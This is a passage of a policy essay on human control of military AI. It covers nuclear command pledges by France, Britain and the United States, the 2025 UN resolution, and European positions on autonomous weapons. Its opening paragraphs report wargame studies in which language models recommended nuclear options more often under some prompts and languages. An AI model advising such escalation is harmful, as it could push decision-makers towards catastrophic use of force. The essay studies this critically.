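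Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. This supports the suspicion that Payne's prompts encouraged escalation, at least for some models. Seven of the eight were most inclined towards nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A French staff therefore could not assume that tests in English apply to a model it uses in French.

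It is also unclear whether people would do better in the same games, because Payne had no human players. In an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options. People playing for hypothetical stakes can be reckless too. In one scenario of the wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Some of the models' apparent indifference to nuclear war may therefore be common to all players, human or machine, when no lives are at stake.

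Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured what people do with a model's advice, so an experiment is still needed in which a person decides whether to act on it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat, an alert officer may reject it. The threat may also stay on the list of options and make a conventional strike look moderate by comparison, an outcome that automation bias makes more likely.

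## What have France and Britain promised about human control of nuclear weapons?

France and Britain have promised to keep people in control of both the advice behind a nuclear decision and the decision itself. They made the promise jointly with the United States on 29 July 2022, three days before a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) commits the three countries to keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

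### What the sentence covers

The promise by France, Britain and the United States is broad because it includes the word "informing". It covers the warning centre, the planners and the crews who carry out an order, as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments affirmed human control only over that decision, which allows software to be used for every step before it.

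But the three governments did not define "critical", so each decides for itself whether a task such as sorting satellite images requires human control or can be left to a program. They didn't explain "control and involvement" either. An officer who forwards a program's assessment without reading it is arguably involved, but few people would say he is in control.

The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies equally to a forty-year-old alarm and a new language model. The governments called the promise "long-standing policy", which suggests they were describing what they already did and expected to change nothing.

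In the same paper they promised procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. Human control depends on this time, because a president with two minutes can do little more than accept or reject what is on the screen. They also promised to be transparent about nuclear policy and doctrine. France has since stopped publishing its warhead total. The wording was loose enough that this doesn't clearly break the promise, since the governments had offered to share modernisation plans and deterrence goals, not warhead numbers.

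None of this is legally binding. The governments listed the sentence among measures that an NPT review conference could endorse, but none has. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). These conferences seek agreement on a single text covering topics from disarmament to civil nuclear power, so the failure doesn't show that anyone objected to human control.

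On 31 October 2025, France repeated the sentence almost word for word on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States in their *Explanation of vote* (2025). The promise had therefore survived a change of American president, but the governments had added no detail to it in three years.

### One president, one prime minister

The promise is easy to keep at the top of the chain of command, because the French president alone decides on nuclear use, however much software his staff use. What human control means in France therefore depends mostly on who checks the information that reaches the president and the orders he sends down.

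The public knows little about human control of nuclear weapons in either country. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, explains that nuclear strategy is reserved for the president and his personal chief of staff. The body that writes experimental doctrine for the French armed forces has no direct link to the nuclear staff, and it left nuclear deterrence out of its concept paper on AI. Outsiders can't tell whether its rules for commanders also apply in the nuclear chain of command or whether the nuclear staff has stricter ones.

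In Britain, control can pass from the prime minister to a submarine commander. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with orders to follow if an attack has wiped out the government. Before opening the letter, a commander who loses contact has to work out whether that has happened. The prime minister may have written it years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why, so much of the judgement falls to the commander.

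If the navy ever gave that commander a program to search the airwaves for signs that Britain still existed, the program's task would be critical by almost any definition. The program would also resemble the sensors in the Soviet Perimeter system. A British crew would still have to fire the missiles, but they might have no other way to check the program's findings.

The word "sovereign" creates a different problem for France's partners, because the promise covers only the decisions of the three governments that made it. If JEWEL, the planned European warning system, sends Paris an assessment produced by software in a German centre, the action that informed the French president will have taken place outside the French chain of command. France could insist that a person check every such assessment on arrival, but that person might see only the result, not the radar data behind it. As forward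 deterrence brings in more partners, more of the relevant software will belong to countries that have not made the promise.

### A subject French officials avoid

Fayet, who works at Ifri, wrote her study for the European Leadership Network, which commissioned similar reviews of British, Chinese and Russian thinking. She found that, as of late 2023, no official French document dealt directly with AI in nuclear command, and only a few French think-tank and academic papers did.

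Her reasons are that France has few nuclear specialists, many of whom thought the technology too immature to study seriously, and that its debate about deterrence is conservative. She also says most officials in the field regard AI as a "non-subject" that would spoil the "purity" of nuclear deterrence.

She attributes the silence to two opposite beliefs. One is that AI in nuclear command would be so dangerous that even discussing it might cause a catastrophe. The other is that nuclear command is too sensitive for anyone to put AI into it, so there is nothing to discuss. The second belief may not stay true, and AI could also enter indirectly, through a shared satellite network or a routine software update, where officials who consider the question closed may not look for it. Disarmament campaigners have complained about this silence since at least 2018, when Initiatives pour le désarmement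 nucléaire criticised an Ifri report on military AI for leaving out nuclear deterrence.

A better argument for French calm is that France plans to retaliate after an attack, or to fire a single warning strike at a time of its choosing, and neither requires a response within minutes. Officially, therefore, AI does not threaten the credibility of the French deterrent. This is a good reason not to automate French decisions, but it has no bearing on how other states will use AI. Benjamin Hautecouverture of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, one of the few French researchers to write regularly on the subject, asks whether AI will encourage those states to strike first or to build larger arsenals. He calls the matter controversial and notes that researchers have found more risks than opportunities.

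French officers have been more enthusiastic. In a paper written during his senior military training, General Pierre Réal welcomed any help from AI in analysing a missile attack and presenting the situation to the authorities. He thought it could save time on analysis, discussion and even asking the other side for an explanation. He also expected AI to find and track enemy launchers, aircraft and submarines far more effectively than current methods do.

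Presenting the situation to the authorities is what "informing" a decision means, so under the 2022 promise a person would have to control it. The last saving Réal describes would be a mistake, because asking an adversary what it is doing is one of the few checks that don't depend on your own sensors. The three governments offered in 2022 to help build secure channels between nuclear capitals. Réal was not stating policy, but Fayet thinks officers like him may be better informed than the think tanks.

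### The drone beside the Rafale

France plans a combat drone to accompany the Rafale, the jet that carries its air-launched nuclear missile. Fayet wrote in 2023 that none of the autonomous systems France was developing would carry nuclear weapons or have a primary role in deterrence. Some might still support deterrence, either as "loyal wingmen" for the nuclear bombers or as underwater drones that clear the route missile submarines take out of Brest.

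On a narrow reading, then, the drone doesn't affect the promise. But Fayet also points out that a nuclear raid, like a conventional one, has to get past fighters and air-defence missiles, and that conventional forces may have to open a corridor for it. A drone flying ahead of the Rafales might lose its link to the pilots and then detect a radar that would expose them. The raid may fail if the drone waits for permission to attack the radar, but if it attacks on its own, carrying out the president's order may depend on an action taken by a program.

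The raid's timing makes this harder, because the drone could start the fighting by destroying a Russian radar while the president was still deciding whether to give the order. The pilots could still turn around at that point, but nobody could call back a missile the drone had already fired.

France could avoid most of this by having an officer approve each radar before take-off and forbidding the drone to attack anything else once the link fails. The drone would then be somewhat less flexible against radars that move. The rule would also be easy to state publicly, and it would make clear that "executing" a nuclear decision includes clearing the way for the bomber. The underwater drones near Brest matter less, because a mistake would probably delay one submarine leaving port while another was already on patrol.

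Fayet infers that the French programme that certifies warheads by computer simulation probably uses AI tools too. The promise of human control hardly applies to this programme, because a mistake there could produce a warhead that fails but would not affect who decides to use it.

### Choosing from the program's list

The promise of human control is weakest when software writes the options. Suppose that during the Baltic crisis a planning program generates 40 possible responses and passes on the three it ranks highest. A team of officers needs 15 minutes to check one option properly, so checking all 40 would take ten hours. In half an hour, they can check two of the three and none of the 37 that the program discarded. The president still chooses freely among the three, so a human has made the decision, but he never sees the mildest workable response if the program ranked it seventeenth.

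French planning for conventional forces allows for something similar. According to Fayet, the military's concept paper on AI keeps the commander at the points of decision while software suggests options in order of priority. The paper treats machines replacing commanders as a smaller risk than commanders trusting an algorithm too much because it has often been right. It recommends that they keep examining the software's suggestions critically, as long as the pace of operations allows. That exception would apply during a missile attack, when critical examination matters most. No French document extends the exception to nuclear decisions, and the 2022 promise of sufficient time suggests that it does not apply to them.

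A government can rely heavily on AI and still keep the promise of human control, as it understands it. In March 2026, less than five months after the United States reaffirmed human control, the commander of American nuclear forces described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to his command's mission. Daryl Kimball quotes the remarks in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data, which a person can supervise, so his statement doesn't contradict the promise. The wording of the promise wouldn't stop Britain or France from relying on AI in the same way.

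Kimball worries that faster software may leave people without proper oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. Staff write the plans long before a crisis, when there is time to check them, so they have less excuse for accepting a program's work unread. Planning so early also means that a mistake can remain in a plan for years, and the president may first encounter it in one of his three options.

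### The vote in New York

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of this use of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France and Britain among the nine opponents, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. The Assembly's disarmament committee had earlier voted 115 to 8 in favour, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

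In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It urges nuclear-armed members of the NPT to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Governments that do so may voluntarily report it to international forums, as far as national security allows. The Assembly quotes the Franco-British promise with approval but doesn't mention that the United States joined in making it.

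So France and Britain voted against a text that endorsed their own policy. In a joint explanation with the United States, they gave one reason, that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint has some basis, because the resolution mentions benefits mainly for disarmament, such as better verification, and doesn't mention the possibility that AI could reduce false alarms in warning systems.

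Other governments made much the same complaint but did not vote no. Australia wanted more on the opportunities but voted yes, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted yes, while asking for more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities. A lack of balance therefore doesn't fully explain why Britain and France voted no. They may also have disliked the request to publish policies, or the fact that the demand covers whole command systems while their own promise covers only "critical" actions. This is a guess, since they gave neither reason.

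No non-nuclear European state voted against the resolution. That includes all nine that have since joined French forward deterrence, so they were willing to differ from France on this question, even if only by abstaining.

The Swiss explanation, in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), is the most useful European one because it contains detailed criticism from a supporter. Switzerland wanted the text to explain what human control involves in the nuclear field and how the follow-up work should proceed. It abstained on a paragraph about the technical limits of AI because it thought the paragraph mixed up AI's weaknesses with those of any digital system, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first objection is partly fair, since intruders threaten every computer network, but the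 paragraph also covered the corruption of training data, which is specific to machine learning.

Russia objected that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. Because the subject is so sensitive, it also wanted to treat it as part of strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. Switzerland made a similar point about definitions but concluded that the work should continue, while Russia concluded that it was premature. The lack of shared definitions also leaves the French and British promise open to different interpretations, though refusing to discuss the terms won't resolve that.

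According to the RSIS (2026) commentary on the vote, the resolution established "a key platform" for continuing talks. That description is generous, since Mexico had stressed that its text created no new process, and the practical result was a place on the agenda for 2026. India, which had abstained, told the disarmament committee in October 2026 that people should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. That adds a nuclear-armed state to those affirming the principle, but in the narrower form that covers only the decision.

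### What could make the promise more precise

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could start with a moratorium on adding AI to nuclear command. France, Britain and the United States already observe voluntary moratoria on nuclear test explosions and on producing fissile material for weapons.

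A test explosion, though, shakes the ground, and a worldwide network of sensors, with 13 facilities in Britain alone, can detect it. Installing a new classifier in a bunker leaves no such trace. A general moratorium would also block software that reduces false alarms or detects intruders, and it would require an agreed definition of AI, which Russia says does not exist.

A list of excluded functions needs no such definition, because a government can reserve a task for people regardless of which software could do it. The Assembly's request already includes one exclusion, that no system should start a decision on nuclear use. A longer list might bar software from discarding a warning signal before an officer has seen it, sending a launch order without a person's authorisation, or changing a target after the president has approved it. Each of these could turn a software fault into a catastrophe,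 which Saltini's standard is meant to rule out.

Option-writing is harder to add to the list because few planners would give up software that calculates fuel and routes, and the same program may also select which plans they see. A better rule would allow the program to rank the options, but it would have to show how many it had rejected and why, and officers would have to examine a sample of the rejects. In the earlier example, checking one rejected plan would take 15 of the 30 minutes, so a government that adopted the rule would have to give its planners more time or fewer options.

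Shared testing standards could provide only limited evidence that the remaining uses are safe. If a program has a failure rate of p per trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble a real nuclear attack.

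Testing the people may be more useful. Examiners could slip bad options into an exercise and count how many the planners reject. If planners rejected 95 out of 100 when given an hour but only 40 when given five minutes, the government would learn how much time people need to exercise control, and could write that into procedure. It would also have a way to measure "involvement", which the 2022 sentence does not provide. Planners would behave differently in a real crisis, but they would probably not catch more of the bad options.

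Confidence-building measures require the least of governments, which can brief each other on their rules, explain which tasks they reserve for people and keep secure lines open between capitals. A line to Moscow would let a French president ask about a suspicious launch, regardless of his own software's output, but it couldn't prove that the answer was honest. Russia wants to hold these discussions mainly among nuclear powers, which would leave out the states on whose territory a nuclear war might begin. In 2022 the three Western powers favoured dialogue with both nuclear and non-nuclear states.

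The usual objection is secrecy, because if France revealed which of its warning tasks depended on AI, an attacker would know which programs to deceive. But a government can publish limits on what its machines may do without revealing how it uses them. This would still tell an adversary that certain steps depend on people, who take time and can be killed, but any adversary would already assume that about a presidential decision. The Assembly also asked only for information that would not harm national security.

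The difficulty of verification is a more serious objection. A technician could replace a warning program the day after an inspector examined it, and no government is likely to let a rival into its nuclear command centre. These problems rule out any arrangement in which France gives up something valuable only because Russia claims to have done the same.

Much of the list doesn't depend on such an exchange. A British rule against discarding warning signals protects Britain from its own mistakes even if Russia has no such rule, and a country with a hidden submarine loses little by taking longer to decide. But an unverified rule can't protect Europeans from a mistake by Russian software.

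France and Britain could begin by checking each other's systems. They have had a joint nuclear steering group since 2025. Each could let a few of the other's cleared experts watch its planners deal with planted errors, without showing them any targets. These experts would not be neutral, but each country has good reason to look for faults in the other's system, because a French missile fired in error could bring Russian retaliation on Britain as well.

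## Why do Europeans want human control over other military AI, and how much do they require?

Most military AI has no role in nuclear command, and the European debate about it centres on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Nuclear planners can take an hour to look for a mistake in a program's work, but a drone over a battlefield may leave only seconds, with nobody watching. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons need not use AI, since a missile that circles until it detects a certain radar frequency can follow a fixed rule.

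European governments and campaigners usually demand meaningful human control, which means that people understand, direct and answer for a use of force, not just formally approve it. They give several reasons, and the reason you accept affects which weapons you would ban.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because of the loss of accountability when such weapons are used (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy missile launchers and it hits an ambulance. The drone can't stand trial. The programmer never intended this and may even have warned that the software struggled in snow. The commander launched the drone in good faith after it had passed its tests. A court generally needs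 intent, or something close to it, to convict someone of a war crime, so perhaps nobody is guilty.

Armies reply that commanders are already responsible for weapons they can't steer after firing, as an artillery officer is for shelling a village. Governments accepted this principle in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva. It places legal duties on states and individuals, not on machines. A human pilot who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a launcher in fog may not be a criminal either, so some deaths in war have no culprit, whatever weapon is used.

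The reply establishes who is formally accountable. Whether it is fair to blame the commander depends on what she could have known. If tests had shown that the drone often confused ambulances with launchers in snow, and she used it in a snowstorm, she was reckless. If nobody knew about the problem, punishing her would only make her a scapegoat.

The argument about responsibility therefore amounts to a demand for predictable weapons and good records. An investigator needs the drone's log to find out whether the software failed, the commander drew the search area too wide or the enemy sent a false signal. Governments moved away from this demand in September 2026, when the experts agreed their final text. Brazil complained that the text left out references to reliability, predictability and traceability that every earlier version had contained, according to an automatic transcript of the United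 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Killing without a decision

Some opponents would object even if the drone made no mistakes and killed only enemy soldiers, because no person would have decided that a particular soldier should die. A sensor measures a shape and its heat, a program matches them to a pattern, and the soldier cannot appeal to anyone's mercy. In their view, the machine denies the soldier's dignity by treating a human being as a set of measurements.

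The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are "never handed over to machines", and Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

Ordinary warfare poses a difficulty for the view that only machines violate the dignity of the people they kill. Artillery kills soldiers whom the gunners never see, and killing out of hatred or revenge hardly seems to show the victim more respect than killing by machine. But these examples don't prove that killing by machine is compatible with dignity, since ordinary warfare may violate dignity too.

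The dignity argument, if it works, applies even to a machine that never errs. But it covers fewer weapons than the slogan "ban killer robots" suggests. A drone that searches for radars doesn't classify people, even if the explosion kills the radar's crew. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC makes roughly this distinction. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, ban unpredictable ones, and restrict the rest.

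Governments have been less receptive to this ethical argument than to legal ones. The 2025 draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assess an autonomous weapon's effects. Cuba and Panama complained that the final text omitted ethical considerations.

### Can software apply the law of war?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, a test called proportionality.

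Distinction is partly a recognition task, which machine learning can do quite well when the target is a tank in a field, but which is much harder when a farmer carries a rifle or a wounded soldier tries to surrender. Proportionality is harder still, because nobody can label thousands of training pictures "excessive" or "acceptable". A bridge, for example, may lose all its military value to an army once its troops have crossed. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments.

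Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that people also misjudge when to fire. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas a machine can wait because it has no life to protect. Russia told the other governments in Geneva that these weapons can reduce harm. Its motives are open to suspicion, but the argument deserves an answer, because banning a weapon that really did spare civilians would lead to more civilian deaths.

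However, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 5 of every 100 targets and drones only 2. If cheap drones allow the army to attack 1,000 targets instead of 100, the number of wrongful attacks rises from 5 to 20. The drones may still be better if the alternative was 1,000 attacks by soldiers. Judging that requires error rates from real fighting under similar conditions, rather than from a manufacturer's tests in clear weather.

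Commanders can also make the hardest judgement, whether an attack is proportionate, before launch. If an officer sends a drone into an otherwise empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes to attack warships, the machine only has to recognise a warship. She couldn't judge proportionality in advance if she sent it over a city for a whole day, because people move. This is the best argument for letting the amount of human control vary with the situation, and most European governments have adopted some version of that approach.

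### Would restraint weaken deterrence?

The military objection to requiring human control is that Russia may not accept the same limits. In a war in the Baltic, jamming would cut many of the links between drones and their operators. Suppose the defenders send 100 drones against a landing force and lose contact with 70. If an operator must approve each strike, only 30 can attack, while an enemy whose drones need no approval could lose the same number of links and still attack with all 100. A Russian planner who knew this would expect weaker resistance on the beaches, so the rule would reduce deterrence by denial.

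That objection is strong against a rule requiring approval for every strike, but much weaker against one that lets the other 70 drones attack landing craft inside a marked stretch of water for the next half hour. The second rule would preserve most of the defenders' strength, and people would still have chosen the place, the time and the kind of target.

Unreliable weapons also deter poorly, because commanders hesitate to use them. An attacker who doesn't know about a drone's faults may fear it anyway, but that fear probably won't last long once the drone has hit something by mistake. The civilians at risk would be the defenders' own citizens or an ally's, because the fighting would be in their towns. If an allied drone destroyed an Estonian bus, other governments might ground their own drones in the middle of the war.

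Allies can disagree over the use of autonomous weapons before any accident happens. If Germany forbade its brigade to launch a drone that the neighbouring brigade relied on, their joint battle plan would have a gap where the two brigades meet. In the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University finds that such national differences are already showing in shared aircraft programmes. France, Germany and Spain have planned highly autonomous uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside a new fighter, and would need to agree on what those aircraft may attack on their own.

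Ukraine's position suggests that a country under attack can still want rules, even though few governments have a better excuse for refusing them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons. However, "would accept" may not mean much, and a protocol would not bind anyone for years.

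### Ban some, regulate the rest

Since 2021 France and Germany have promoted a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and allow the others under conditions that keep people in control.

The 2025 draft shows what the tiers could contain. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit. For other weapons and uses, it required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon or that it would deactivate itself. They were also to test the weapon in realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce automation bias.

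The first tier arguably bans what is already illegal, since an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether or not it contains a computer. But the draft also told states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer such weapons, apart from a minimum quantity for training and countermeasures. That would stop such a weapon years before a court could judge how someone had used it. A shared text would also make it harder for each army to interpret the law in its own way, which is a reason Austria gives for wanting one.

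Campaigners would put more weapons in the first tier. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and any others that people can't meaningfully control. This would ban some weapons that a careful army might be able to use lawfully, such as a sentry gun in a fenced-off border zone. Whether the ban would go too far depends mostly on whether one accepts the dignity argument.

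Governments disagree about whether the two tiers survived the final negotiations in September 2026. France and Spain say the agreed text keeps both prohibitions and regulations. Cuba says it fails to reflect the two-tier approach, and Brazil says it dilutes the prohibitions and leaves out weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. These accounts may be compatible, since a government that feared losing the prohibitions altogether might still count weakened ones as a tier. Austria blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

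### What European governments ask for

France and Germany reached their common position from very different starting points. In 2019 Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations found that France discussed military AI openly, while Germany largely did not. Siddi found the same contrast in a 2021 survey of national strategies, in the book edited by Morgan and Péczeli. In 2019 France became the first EU member to publish a strategy for AI in defence.

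Germany has since become one of the most active governments in the Geneva talks, but less has changed at home. Mako points out that its national security strategy does not cover military AI, and that detailed thinking on the subject is still confined to lower-level studies. German officials now have a clear public position on which weapons to prohibit, but have said much less about how they want to fight with the ones they would allow.

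The table summarises the positions of five governments. Türkiye represents NATO's exposed flank, though it lies in the south-east. Its position comes from a statement in a United Nations transcript of September 2026, and the other four come mainly from Mako's comparison.

| Government | What it would prohibit | Human involvement it asks for | New treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Weapons entirely outside human control and the chain of command | Sufficient control over the weapon's whole life, including its programming | Ready to negotiate in 2025 |
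| Germany | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | People decide over life and death; the degree of control depends on the weapon and the situation | Ready to negotiate in 2025 |
| Britain | Weapons without "context-appropriate" human involvement | Enough for meaningful control, judged case by case | Did not join the 2025 call for negotiations |
| Netherlands | Relies mainly on existing IHL | Depends on the operational context | Chaired the expert talks |
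| Türkiye | Nothing beyond existing IHL | No constant direct control | Opposes a binding one |

France's prohibition covers only weapons outside the chain of command, which no general would buy because commanders could not control them. France classes the weapons that armies do want as "partially autonomous" and allows them if people have set limits on what they do.

Britain's policy has a similar loophole. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. A weapon therefore doesn't count as fully autonomous if the defence ministry judges the human involvement appropriate. A strict ministry could apply this definition sensibly, but outsiders can't use it to show that a ministry is being too lax. Mako places Britain close to the United States, which also prefers "appropriate" human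 judgement to a fixed threshold.

Germany's statement that people must decide over life and death is firmer, but it leaves open when they must decide. A commander who launches a drone to attack any missile launcher it finds has arguably already decided to attack one it finds half an hour later. If that counts as a human decision, Germany's position is close to France's, but if a person has to decide on the particular target, Germany would ban much more than France.

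Mako reports that various Nordic, Baltic, central and eastern European members of NATO share the Dutch preference for flexibility. They would have to fight first if Russia attacked, so they have an obvious reason not to want rigid rules.

### A drone that loses its link

During the Baltic crisis, a NATO officer sends a drone to search a stretch of enemy-held coast for mobile missile launchers. After ten minutes, jamming cuts its communications link. The drone keeps searching, and its program identifies a vehicle as a launcher. Nobody can confirm the identification or call the drone back.

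As with the missile alarms, the chance that the program is right depends partly on how rare real targets are. Suppose the program recognises 95 per cent of launchers but also mistakes 1 lorry in 100 for a launcher. In a district with 2 launchers and 200 lorries, it will on average identify about 1.9 launchers correctly and mistake 2 lorries for launchers, so an attack is slightly more likely to hit a lorry than a launcher.

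| Where the drone may search | Launchers | Lorries | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Chance that an attack hits a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 2 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 49% |
| Whole district, better program | 2 | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| One military site | 1 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 96% |

In this example, confining the drone to a military site helps more than making the program ten times better at recognising lorries, although the drone then can't attack a launcher that leaves the site. The commander also needs to set a time limit, because a launcher that was alone at noon may be parked next to a school an hour later, and a program that only recognises launchers won't detect the school. If the link is down, a self-deactivation timer may be the only way to stop the drone.

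The governments would first have to agree that the drone is an autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert talks, recorded that they should apply their definition based on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. So a drone that normally waits for an operator would seem to count if it can select and attack targets after losing the link. A drone also counts if the officer gives it a category of target, such as any launcher in the area, and it chooses which one to attack. In den Bosch treated targets differently if people had already identified them as a specific group, such as one particular formation, which implies that a drone sent only after that formation may not count.

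That distinction makes sense, but jamming can blur it. If a drone loses sight of the formation and finds similar vehicles in the next valley, its target has changed from a specific group to a category of vehicles without anyone giving a new order.

Applying the national positions takes some guesswork. France would probably accept the drone at the military site, since staff had set its limits in advance. Türkiye probably would too, because it told the experts that their text doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Britain and the Netherlands would ask about the surroundings, and might accept the drone at the site but refuse it in the district. Germany would probably accept the drone at the site as well, if it counts the launch order as the human decision.

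So all five could plausibly allow the same strike. They would be more likely to disagree if the drone pursued the launcher out of the site, or if its target were a group of soldiers instead of a vehicle. The 2025 draft dealt with pursuit by prohibiting weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. France has since said that the final text omits limits on such changes, among other subjects.

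### Rules inside NATO and the EU

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most relevant to the drone because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The allies didn't say how much human control an attack requires, which is probably why countries with views as different as Germany's and Türkiye's could agree.

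The European Parliament has gone further and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing from its research service (Clapp, 2025). The Parliament can't impose one, because defence is mostly a national matter. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes military use for the same reason. It covers facial recognition sold to the police, but not a targeting program sold only to the army.

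The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint EU weapons research, sets a stricter condition: it won't support lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Its regulation applies this to attacks on people, so a drone that hunts launchers could probably still qualify. A government can also avoid the condition by paying for a weapon from its own budget. Even so, the regulation is one of the few places where "meaningful human control" has legal force in Europe, and a company that wants the money has to show what the term means in a design.

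Governments have also tried voluntary promises that extend beyond Europe. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. The declaration isn't binding, so governments that refused to endorse it were declining even to state its principles.

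### Two more years in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end of the experts' talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Mako, who counts only parties to the convention, puts the number at 39, including France and Germany. The number of states ready to negotiate passed 70 during the March 2026 session, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. The experts then agreed their final text by consensus on 5 September.

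They reached it partly by leaving the disputes for later. Germany called the text an excellent result given the differences. Austria said the text fell well short of expectations and another round of discussions would solve nothing. France wanted to negotiate but said it would accept whatever mandate could win consensus. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

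The convention's review conference began on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Seven countries had proposed beforehand to start negotiating binding rules. Three of them, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, are in the EU, but France and Germany were not among the seven. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

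The conference gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the instrument could be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity.

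Both reactions are reasonable. The previous mandate was only for a set of elements, while the new one is for the instrument itself, which France and Germany had been working towards. But the governments that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and the new mandate does not make that harder.

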